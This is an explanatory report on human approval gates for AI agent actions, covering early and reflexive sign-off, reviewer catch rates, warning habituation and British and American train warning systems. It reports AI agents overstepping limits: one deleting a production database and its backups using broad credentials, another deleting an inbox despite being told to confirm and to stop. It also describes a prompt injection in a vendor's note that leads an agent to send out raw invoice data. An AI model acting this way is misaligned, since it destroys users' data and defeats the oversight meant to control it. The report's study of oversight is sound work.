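# Human approval gates for AI actions: preventing early and automatic sign-off

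## What an approval gate does, and how a sign-off can become empty

An approval gate makes an AI system's action wait until a person approves or refuses it. Gates matter most for AI agents. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them partly on its own initiative, using tools when a goal calls for them. While a chatbot produces text for someone to read, an agent can also run commands on a computer, send email, spend money or change a database, and it may take dozens of such steps between one human instruction and the next. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them have people approve individual operations while the agent works.

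An approval gate works as a safeguard only if the person's answer depends on what the action would do. People can approve an action before they have enough information to know its effects, or out of habit even when they have the facts.

### How a gate pauses an action

An agent combines a language model with ordinary software. Some of the text the model produces is a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and supplies its arguments, such as which order to cancel. The software reads the request and carries it out. A gate sits between the request and its execution. The pending action is the exact action waiting at the gate, including its arguments and target.

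OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes how an approval gate works. A developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or under some condition (in one example, when an email's subject line contains the word "refund"). When the model calls that tool, the software first checks for an existing decision. If it finds an approval, it runs the tool without asking anyone. If it finds no decision, it pauses the run and returns a record of what is pending, including the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* calls this pause an interruption. The application shows the record to a person and passes back their decision, and the run resumes where it stopped.

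The pause can last a long time, because the software can save the whole run to a database and reload it when somebody answers. OpenAI suggests storing a version marker with the saved run in case the agent's code changes in the meantime. An approval normally covers one call, specified by an identifier, but a setting named "always_approve" extends the approval to every later call to that tool for the rest of the run. This is a standing permission, a rule that approves a class of future actions in advance.

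An approval gate has to sit in the software that executes an agent's calls, so that it works however the model interprets its instructions. Telling the agent to ask first does not create a gate, because the instruction is just more text for the model to interpret. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

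### Why gates exist

The plainest reason to require approval before an action is that agents act fast and some actions cannot be undone. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, this took nine seconds and one call to the company's cloud provider. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it hit a credentials problem. Techzine reports that it then attempted a fix on its own, using an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. Nine seconds is too short for anyone to step in usefully, so a person could have prevented the loss only before the call.

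Wang and colleagues also argue that a request like "fix this bug" doesn't specify which side effects the user would accept, and that the answer may depend on things the user knows but never wrote down. Even a better model cannot recover a fact that is missing from its inputs, so somebody has to ask the user.

That argument does not show that the user will answer well, and at least one large developer has moved away from asking. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the user with an automated check as the default reviewer for most subscription plans of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites, among other evidence, an experiment in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

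The law supplies another reason. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that covers certain sensitive uses (listed in Annex III) and AI in certain regulated products (Annex I). A coding agent tidying up a database would not normally fall into it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. The article does not specify how many bad outputs they have to catch.

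A provider could satisfy much of this without an approval gate. Paragraph 5, however, requires one for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

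These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to its recitals, the delay was because technical standards were late and national authorities were set up late. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

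### Four moments and two kinds of empty approval

Suppose an agent is cleaning up a test database, which developers use for experiments and can lose without serious harm. It requests permission to delete 200 old rows, and the owner reads the request and approves it. Before the deletion runs, another script changes a connection setting so that it points to the production database, which customers depend on and which has two million rows. The command is unchanged, but nobody has checked how many of those two million rows it matches.

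Four moments matter in a case like this:

1. The situation arises: the facts that make the action safe or dangerous come into being.
2. The prompt appears.
3. The person responds.
4. The action runs.

A sound approval needs them in that order. In the database case, the most important fact was the switch to production, which happened after the response and before the run.

An approval is anticipatory if the person gives it before the pending action and the relevant facts exist or are shown. The gap can be half a second, as when someone is typing in another window and presses Enter just as a prompt opens and takes the keystroke. With a standing permission, the gap can be hours or weeks. The database owner was not careless. Everything on the screen was true when the owner read it, but the approval came too early for the action that eventually ran.

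The facts a reviewer needs can also exist but be missing from the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and finds 31 with uninformative approvals, in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. A user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, and several steps later the agent requests permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer could study the prompt carefully without finding the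 problem.

In another version of the database story, the connection already points to production when the prompt appears, and the prompt shows the production server's name and the number of rows. The owner has approved forty harmless requests that afternoon and presses Enter on this one too. This is a reflexive approval, which the person gives after the prompt appears but without regard to what it shows. Wang and colleagues write of users becoming "OK-button machines". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions against reading a string of approvals as a sign of growing trust, since it may equally reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

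The two failures need different repairs. A control that discards early input, like those railways and machine builders use, would catch the stray Enter key, but the owner could still approve the forty-first prompt of the afternoon without reading it. Closer reading would help with that prompt, but it could not have saved the production database in the original story, because Enter was pressed before there was anything to read.

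Real accidents are more complicated than either story. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live system, including a database with years of course data, instead of just cleaning up duplicates. It did this through Terraform, which creates and removes cloud resources according to a "state" file recording what it manages. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* lists four things that had to combine: a state file missing from the local machine, a mode that skips permission prompts, an archived state file unpacked into the active folder, and Grigorev's approval to run "terraform destroy". Terraform takes the target of that command from the state file, so what Grigorev approved depended on which state file was in the folder.

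### When a yes carries information

An approval tells us something only if people approve dangerous actions less often than safe ones. Two rates describe how a reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of dangerous pending actions that the reviewer refuses. The false refusal rate is the share of safe ones that the reviewer also refuses. The likelihood ratio puts them together:

P(approve | dangerous) / P(approve | safe) = (1 − catch rate) / (1 − false refusal rate)

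A ratio of 1 means that reviewers approve dangerous actions as often as safe ones, so an approval gives no information about whether an action is dangerous. A ratio of 0 means that they approve no dangerous actions. For values in between, multiplying the odds that an action is dangerous before review by the ratio gives the odds after approval.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review requests from a simulated agent, half of which were unsafe. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the benign ones, so they approved unsafe requests about 0.60 times as often as benign ones. With the best of the four interfaces, which stated the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps, the figures were 24.2% and 85.8%, a ratio of about 0.28. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, the chance that an approved request was dangerous would be about 1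 in 166 with the conventional prompt and 1 in 350 with the better interface. Approval therefore reduces the risk, but perhaps by less than people imagine when they hear that a human signed off.

The ratio can mislead on its own. A reviewer who approves half of the dangerous actions and all of the safe ones scores 0.5. A reviewer who approves 5% of the dangerous actions and 10% of the safe ones also scores 0.5, but blocks 90% of the legitimate work. Hossain and colleagues pair the two approval rates because an interface can cut unsafe approvals simply by making people reject everything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach oversight through signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that distinguishes between the ability to tell two kinds of case apart and a general readiness to say yes.

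An overall approval rate is even less informative. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a flawless reviewer would have the same approval rate as someone who refused 3% at random.

The ratio also depends on what counts as dangerous. In Yan's study, 34 people approved or refused every action of a simulated assistant. They approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and 94.1% of the required ones, a ratio of about 0.43. But one of the seven out-of-task actions was phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved and few people would consider dangerous. Without it, the ratio drops to about 0.34.

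Reflexive approval pushes the ratio towards 1 because the answer no longer depends on what the prompt shows. Anticipatory approval can do the same even if the reviewer reads every prompt perfectly. The database owner approved before the connection changed. Unless something on the screen hinted at the change, the owner was as likely to approve in the cases that ended badly as in those that ended well. A study that presents people with finished scenarios cannot detect this problem, since the danger is already present when the prompt appears. A gate whose reviewers did well in such a study could still let the deletion reach production.

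## How people answer repeated approval prompts

The most direct way to test whether people read approval prompts is to plant one they should refuse. The planted prompt shows a dangerous action, but approving it runs nothing dangerous. When Anthropic tested this on people using a coding agent, 86.4% of them approved the planted prompt. People may stop taking in a message they have seen many times, as experiments on computer security warnings suggest. They may also sensibly stop checking because nearly everything an agent asks to do is harmless.

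### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving the prompt did no damage.

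Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6% with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

Each tester faced only one dangerous prompt, so the decline was measured across different people rather than over one person's session. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the prompt's position at random. If the position wasn't random, the people who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

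About five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command early in the session, before they had much time to tire, so fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the misses. Some testers may have already formed a habit of approving prompts in earlier work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have decided that damage to someone else's test environment didn't matter to them.

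*Let the Agent Do It?* offers some support for that last possibility. In its survey, 82.2% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Anthropic's testers had no code of their own to protect, so the same people might catch more on their employer's production server. But they also knew that someone was assessing them, which usually makes people more careful. The test results don't show which effect was larger.

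Anthropic also had an interest in a low human score, because it published the study to justify replacing human approval with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The announcement gives no examples of the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. Anthropic describes the participants as professional testers in the text but as developers in its chart. In an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic was more guarded and conceded that handing the job to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

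### Approval rates in everyday use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (93% in the earlier post). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but a flawless reviewer would also approve most requests if most were harmless. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, users who approve 97% are refusing too many. The approval rate also doesn't measure whether they refuse the right commands.

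The 97% approval rate also covers only the prompts that still reach people. Many users have standing permissions for common commands. If those permissions cover mostly routine requests, the remaining requests should be riskier than average, and approving 97% of them would be more worrying. Anthropic does not break the figure down in a way that would show whether this is the case.

The company's better evidence comes from comparing commands with plans, which Claude Code can present for approval before it begins work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they do push back when something prompts them to think. But users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, and sending one back is a normal step in agreeing on what to build. A request to run the tests, within a plan the user has already accepted, offers much less to object to. A careful reviewer could easily reject 40% of plans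 and 3% of commands.

### How much an approval lowers the risk

The catch rate from the experiment gives a likelihood ratio for these approvals, with dangerous commands on top and safe ones below:

0.864 / 0.97 ≈ 0.89

Anthropic did not publish how often the testers approved safe commands, so the 97% from production use stands in for that rate. Mixing two groups is awkward but makes little difference here. The testers could not have approved more than 100% of safe commands, so their ratio could not be lower than 0.864.

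Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous before review. Among approved commands, the rate is about 0.89 in 1,000, so human review has removed roughly a ninth of the risk. In a run of 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, these reviewers would stop one or two of the ten and refuse about 300 safe commands. With the 5% catch rate from late in a session, the rate among approved commands rises to 0.98 in 1,000, so an approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe.

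The experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan gave much better ratios (about 0.60 and 0.43), but their participants only had to review requests, and should have refused a large share of them. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on their 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Anthropic's testers also had a coding task to do, and the one bad prompt could come after dozens of ordinary ones. That is closer to how people use agents at work, so the better ratios are probably too optimistic for everyday use. However, the kinds of danger also differed, and most people can recognise an unwanted $25 lounge pass more easily than a destructive shell command.

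### Habituation to security warnings

Computers interrupted people with security warnings long before coding agents existed, and researchers have measured how attention changes when the same warnings keep appearing. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, distinguish it from habit, which is a learned action that a cue sets off, such as pressing Enter whenever a box appears. Habituation happens earlier, in perception, when the person takes in less of what is on the screen without deciding to. Either can lead to a reflexive approval.

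According to the theory these researchers use, the brain forms a model of a stimulus when it first encounters it, then compares later stimuli against that model. The response weakens when they match closely and recovers when they don't. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) tested this in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, first with 25 people in a brain scanner, then with 80 people on their own computers, where mouse cursor movements served as a proxy for attention. In both experiments, people habituated more to warnings that always looked the same than to warnings whose appearance kept changing.

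A single session cannot show whether people recover from habituation overnight, so Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, scanned 15 people and tracked their eye movements at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 20 unchanging warnings that each appeared four times. Some of the other images were new, which let the researchers separate habituation from tiredness.

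Brain activity and eye movements both dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and declined further over the week. In the longer 2018 paper, Vance and colleagues found that the average number of fixations, the points on which the eyes come to rest, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced the number by about a quarter of a fixation. People regained an average of 0.37 of a fixation overnight, a partial recovery. In the brain scans, overnight recovery was clear on days two to four but not detectable on day five.

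The participants also had to rate the severity of each warning, and they did so on 99.8% of trials. An approval gate's log of responses could be just as complete even if its users were looking at the prompts less and less.

People who look at a familiar warning less may still respond correctly, because they may recognise it at a glance. The second experiment in the 2018 paper therefore recorded what people did. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own Android phones. They used an app store that the researchers had built but claimed to have no connection with. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. Four permissions were off limits, including "Charge purchases to your credit card" and "Sell your web-browsing data". The students passed a quiz on the four and knew they could lose their course credit if they installed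 too many apps that requested them.

At the start, students who saw warnings that always looked the same rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, they rejected 55%. They saw fewer than five warnings a day, about 71 in all, and each additional warning lowered the odds of rejection by nearly 3%. After a break of a day or more, the odds of rejection were about 2.2 times as high, although that estimate is imprecise. A developer supervising a coding agent can answer 71 prompts in one session.

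An alarming appearance does little to stop people from tuning out a repeated warning. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020), Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots, six times each. Some brain regions, including one that other studies link to the anticipation of bad events, responded more strongly to the warnings, but in those regions the responses to warnings and screenshots faded similarly with repetition. As the images were repeated, activity increased in areas associated with mind-wandering.

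Unlike these warnings, an approval prompt contains a different command each time, though its frame stays the same. An earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues describe suggests that a new command often doesn't restore attention. Participants clicked through the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and when the message inside changed, only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to a third. Anthropic's test had much the same design. The close match between 14% and 13.6% is presumably a coincidence, but both results suggest that people respond to the frame and miss what is in it.

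Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which habituation to everyday notifications carried over to security warnings. The researchers argue that this can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart, and that making warnings look or work differently reduces it. An agent's request to delete a database normally appears in the same box as its request to list the files in a folder, so the design does very little to distinguish them.

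### Habituation or reasonable trust

Students in the app-store experiment may have learned from experience that the warnings were empty, since nothing bad ever happened to those who ignored one. Vance and colleagues accept that this may have played a part. They point out, however, that students whose warnings kept changing their appearance also came to no harm, yet still rejected 76% of the forbidden apps at the end. Since neither group came to harm, this experience cannot explain the gap of 21 percentage points between them. Participants also still considered the forbidden permissions dangerous at the end of the study, rating them 6.0 on average on a seven-point scale of concern.

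With coding agents, the case for trust is stronger, because reading takes time and most requests are fine. At eight seconds per decision, as in Yan's experiment, and again assuming that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who reads every prompt spends about two and a quarter hours for each dangerous command they meet. Even if they never miss one, reading saves time only if the average dangerous command would take longer than that to fix. Clicking through is therefore sensible in a scratch folder with a backup, where the fix would be quicker, but not in a production database, where it would plainly take longer.

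Reasonable trust differs from habituation in how a person responds when the evidence changes. Someone who trusts an agent for good reasons should still stop when a prompt names the production server, while someone who is habituated will approve it because they no longer take in what the prompt says. A sensible decision to stop reading prompts has the same effect, because people who approve without looking catch almost none of the problems a prompt shows.

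In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over about seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. They split each reviewer's record at its midpoint in time. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half to 36.8% in the late half, while formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenths of reviewers' records, comments on specific lines fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

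In the same projects, the approval rate for code from human programmers fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' submissions were not getting shorter either. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most. Yu and colleagues regard this as the best sign of habituation, because people who had merely gained confidence would have kept inspecting as closely as before.

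That inference is weaker than it looks, because reviewers comment mostly when they want something changed. Better code would therefore earn more approvals and fewer comments even from a reviewer who stayed just as attentive. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. The change is also modest. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a further analysis of reviewers of agents' code, puts it at a quarter of a standard deviation, possibly too small to show up in the vocabulary of their comments. Even the latest reviews ended in approval less than half the time, far below 97%.

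### What developers report about their own approvals

Surveys of developers give some support to both readings. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Yet many also described what reasonable trust should look like, with 76.6% saying they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% saying they did so when a request was unexpected.

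The survey answers are hard to reconcile with a test in which 86.4% approved a clearly dangerous command. The test and the survey involved different people, and people tend to overstate their own diligence. Being selectively careful is also difficult in practice, because a person has to look at a request to know that it is a deletion, and habituation weakens that first look. Someone can sincerely intend to study every deletion and still approve one out of habit.

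In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Developers distinguished somewhat between types, with the share ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

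Among people who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. These results don't show that awareness causes carelessness, since people who know about incidents may be more candid about their shortcuts. But they give little reason to expect that telling developers to be careful would fix the problem.

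In the survey, developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve, without careful checking, four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of changes gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

Some people respond to repeated prompts by turning them off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had let the agent act without prompting them, because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

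Showing people fewer prompts did not make them choosier in Yan's experiment. For a second group of participants, an automated reviewer allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group approved 46.1% of those seven, while people who decided on every action approved 40.3%. A third group, who set their own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts each, approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that reached them, although they saw only the kinds of action they had asked to decide case by case. Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes are probably too few to produce the decline that Anthropic measured after 50, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a full working day. It does suggest that people approve unwanted actions for reasons other than fatigue, and that those reasons would remain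 if prompts were rare.

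## Train drivers who acknowledge warnings early or by reflex

British train drivers have acknowledged warnings by hand for more than a century. Recorders on modern trains log each acknowledgement to a fraction of a second, and these records include cases where drivers pressed the button before the warning sounded. Accident histories describe other drivers who pressed it and then passed a red signal. The press lets the train continue when it would otherwise stop, so its effect is similar to that of approving an agent's action, though the two aren't quite the same.

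### How the Automatic Warning System works

Britain's main lines have used the Automatic Warning System (AWS) since the 1950s. On the track, it uses a pair of magnets between the rails, normally about 180 metres before a signal. A train at 60 mph reaches the signal just under seven seconds after passing them. The first magnet is permanent and sets off a warning in the cab unless the second, an electromagnet, cancels it. The electromagnet has power only when the signal is green, so a power cut causes a needless warning rather than a false all-clear.

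According to RSSB's *AWS and TPWS Handbook* (2015), the British rail industry's manual for drivers and signallers, the driver hears a bell at a green signal and doesn't have to respond. At a yellow or red signal, the driver hears a horn and has two to three seconds to press a button, or the emergency brake comes on. Pressing the button stops the horn and changes an indicator in the cab from black to a pattern of black and yellow segments, the "sunflower". According to *Automatic Warning System (AWS)*, a history of the equipment, the sunflower is a reminder that the driver has acknowledged the warning and has full responsibility for controlling the train.

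AWS stops the train if the driver doesn't answer a warning, so it protects against a driver who has collapsed. An approval gate has the same safe default if the agent stays paused until somebody answers. Neither protects against a person who answers but takes no notice. *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, by McLeod, Walker and Mills, quotes a railway author as saying that the makers of a 1930s forerunner of AWS never imagined a driver would ignore the warning. It also quotes Stanley Hall, an experienced railwayman, on the 1996 crash at Watford Junction. Hall said it seemed inconceivable that a driver could acknowledge two warnings and still not brake for the red signal, but he accepted that it happens.

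The horn carries very little information, and the only response common to all its warnings is pressing the button to cancel it. It sounds the same for a red signal, which means stop, as for a double yellow, which often means only be ready to slow down. After derailments at Morpeth in 1969 and Nuneaton in 1975, British Railways also installed magnets ahead of the warning signs for some speed restrictions, and the horn now covers some level crossings too. On some single-track lines it also sounds for trains travelling in the direction the warning doesn't apply to. A lineside sign then marks the warning as irrelevant, but the driver still has to cancel it.

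### Drivers who press automatically

McLeod and colleagues studied whether the extra uses of AWS had made drivers less reliable. Of the 277 drivers they surveyed, 155 (56%) said they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once. Most of those said it had happened between one and six times, and only about 2% said it happened every day. These are probably underestimates, since people don't easily remember something they did without paying attention.

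About a fifth of the reasons drivers gave for cancelling warnings automatically concerned the extra uses, such as a horn for a speed restriction that seemed less important than the signals ahead. Other reasons included the large number of warnings and long stretches of running under yellow signals. More than three-quarters of the drivers had come across a magnet they weren't expecting, and 16% had been confused about what a warning meant.

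The researchers used discussions with drivers to build 20 scenarios that they thought were typical of the network. In one, trains bunch up behind an emergency speed restriction, and a driver who is already going slowly has to cancel one warning after another but do nothing else. In another, warnings for temporary speed restrictions arrive too quickly for the driver to match each one to its sign, so the driver cancels them just to keep the brakes off. The warnings have then become an obstacle to driving the train. A developer who has to click every ten seconds to let an agent continue is in much the same position.

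Industry incident records from 1996 to 2002 suggest that this is dangerous. Trains most often passed red signals because the driver had failed to respond to an earlier caution signal. McLeod and colleagues explain that in these cases the driver cancels the warning correctly but misreads the situation and doesn't brake in time. They call this a mode error and conclude that we should assume the extra uses of AWS have made drivers less reliable. The drivers, however, wanted to keep the extra warnings and thought the network would be less safe if the horn sounded only for signals. Both views could be right, because an extra warning can help where it is meant to while weakening the driver's response to warnings everywhere else.

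### Drivers who press before the horn

The researchers also obtained a small sample of on-train recorder data, covering 11 occasions when the horn sounded. On seven of them, the driver was already pressing the button before the horn started. On the other four, the driver waited for the horn and pressed after an average of 0.60 seconds (range 0.49 to 0.89). A chart of the same data shows one press after a bell, which needs no acknowledgement.

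Eleven warnings are far too few to estimate how often drivers press early. Even if the warnings were independent, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%. They weren't independent, since McLeod and colleagues describe the data as a snapshot of a specific day, driver, driving style and route. The sample shows that early pressing happens and that a driver can do it repeatedly, but not that most drivers do it.

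Pressing early is not necessarily careless. The researchers think the driver was responding to the sight of the magnet on the track ahead. A driver who knows the route and has already seen a yellow signal beyond the magnet knows that the horn is coming and what it will mean. That driver has the relevant information before pressing, and pressing early prevents the horn from blaring while they try to concentrate on braking.

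The timing of the equipment may also cause early presses. *Automatic Warning System*, a technical description of the version on British Railways' older diesel trains, gives the delay between the permanent magnet and the horn as one second. A driver who reacted within 0.6 seconds of the magnet disappearing under the cab would press before hearing anything. The recorded train may have had different equipment, but a short delay like this would make an attentive driver appear to acknowledge the warning too soon.

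A driver who has seen only the magnets presses the button at the same moment as one who has seen the signal. The same pair of magnets can produce a bell or a horn, so the driver can't tell from them what the signal is showing, and on a curve or in fog may not have seen the signal yet. This is the kind of early response an approval gate needs to prevent, because the driver acknowledges the warning before knowing what the signal shows. The recorder logged the button, the horn and the brakes, but it couldn't log where the driver was looking.

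The driver's actions after cancelling don't settle the question. The driver began braking on three of the 11 occasions and accelerated on five. McLeod and colleagues consider accelerating mostly legitimate, since a warning doesn't always call for a lower speed. They were more puzzled that the driver never began braking before the horn, because they would have expected someone who had read the signal in advance to do so fairly often. But the sample includes only three braking events, so this may be chance.

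### Whether the equipment accepts an early press

A driver may already be holding the button down when the horn starts. If the equipment only checks whether the button is down, the driver has cancelled the warning before hearing it. If it responds to the button's release, the driver can silence the horn by letting go. If it requires a complete new press, the early press has no effect, and the driver has to let go and start again.

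The published descriptions suggest that releasing the button matters. *Automatic Warning System (AWS)* says the driver presses and releases the button to cancel the horn and the automatic braking. That would make it an edge-triggered input, which responds to a change in the button's position rather than to the button being held down. On the older diesel trains, the button changes the indicator to the yellow and black "sunflower" only after a caution warning has arrived, so pressing and releasing it too soon doesn't produce the sunflower. RSSB's handbook gives a deadline for acknowledging the horn but no earliest time.

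These descriptions leave unclear whether a driver cancels the warning by pressing the button before the horn sounds and releasing it afterwards. McLeod and colleagues don't report whether any of the seven early presses had to be repeated. If the release alone is enough, a driver could approach every magnet with the button held down and let go when the horn sounds. This would be better than accepting a held button, because the driver couldn't cancel the horn before it started, but it would still take less thought than a new press.

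*Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2004 Italian study by Pasquini, Rizzo and Save of a driver who missed a stop signal despite acknowledging an audible warning. The three researchers saw many experienced drivers resting a finger on the acknowledgement button, ready to silence the alert as soon as it sounded. Many pressed it without looking at the screen that showed what the alert meant. Pasquini and colleagues blamed the alerts, which were usually uninformative or inaccurate. A rule that rejects early presses would not have changed much here, because the drivers waited for the sound and then pressed without checking what it meant.

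### Alerters and sleeping drivers

Whereas AWS responds to the state of a signal, an alerter, which is common on American locomotives, responds to the driver's inactivity. It has a timer that restarts whenever the driver uses certain controls, such as the throttle or the horn. If the driver uses none of them for a set period, the alerter gives a warning, and the driver can restart the timer by using one of those controls or pressing a reset button. If the driver still doesn't respond, the locomotive cuts its power and applies the brakes. The driver has nothing to read or decide, so a response can show at most that somebody in the cab is awake.

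A collision near Sugar Valley, Georgia, on 9 August 1990 raised doubts about even that. At about 3:13 a.m., a Norfolk Southern freight train ran past a stop signal at the end of a siding and hit another freight train, killing three crew members. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the driver failed to stop because he was asleep, distracted or inattentive. It also faulted the other crew members on his train for not stepping in.

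The driver's train had a working alerter. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991) reconstructs what probably happened from the event recorder, which showed no activity after the driver's last throttle movement. The alerter should have activated about 60 seconds later, before the collision. It didn't stop the train, so the investigators inferred that the driver had reacted to it in some way.

Investigators thought the driver might have reset the alerter without fully waking up. Its light began to flicker about ten seconds before the alarm, brightly enough in a dark cab for a sleeping person to perceive it through closed eyelids. An expert had advised that a sleeper can recognise a familiar signal and respond to it by reflex. Touching the windscreen wiper switch would have reset the timer. This is a reconstruction, as nobody saw him do it, but the NTSB concluded that the system was so easy to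 reset that a driver could do it "by reflex action without conscious thought".

Older alerters, by contrast, interrupted drivers or interfered with their work, and drivers often tampered with them. The NTSB had to ask for an alerter that was harder to satisfy than the Sugar Valley device but not so irritating that drivers would disable it. It recommended research into one that required a "cognitive" response, meaning a response that a person couldn't give by reflex.

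NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999) reports that the Federal Railroad Administration, the US railway safety regulator, dropped that research in 1997. The regulator had approved money for a prototype alerter that drivers couldn't reset while dozing, but the contractor withdrew because it expected systems that stop trains automatically to leave no market for a better alerter. The regulator gave much the same reason for dropping the idea, and added that it was tackling fatigue directly. The NTSB replied that automatic systems would not be widespread enough for the foreseeable future.

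The same letter followed another fatal collision, near Delia, Kansas, in July 1997. The driver probably fell asleep while his train was passing through a siding, which took more than nine minutes. His locomotive had no alerter. The NTSB thought an ordinary one might have helped him stay awake, but it asked the regulator to require cognitive alerters on every line without automatic train separation. An alerter that a dozing person can reset may still wake some people, so the weakness found at Sugar Valley doesn't justify having none.

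### An alerter reset by a machine

At Hoxie, Arkansas, the driver may not have needed to respond to warnings even by reflex. At about 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, a southbound Union Pacific freight train passed a stop signal and hit a northbound one head-on. The collision killed two crew members, injured two more and forced about 500 residents to leave their homes.

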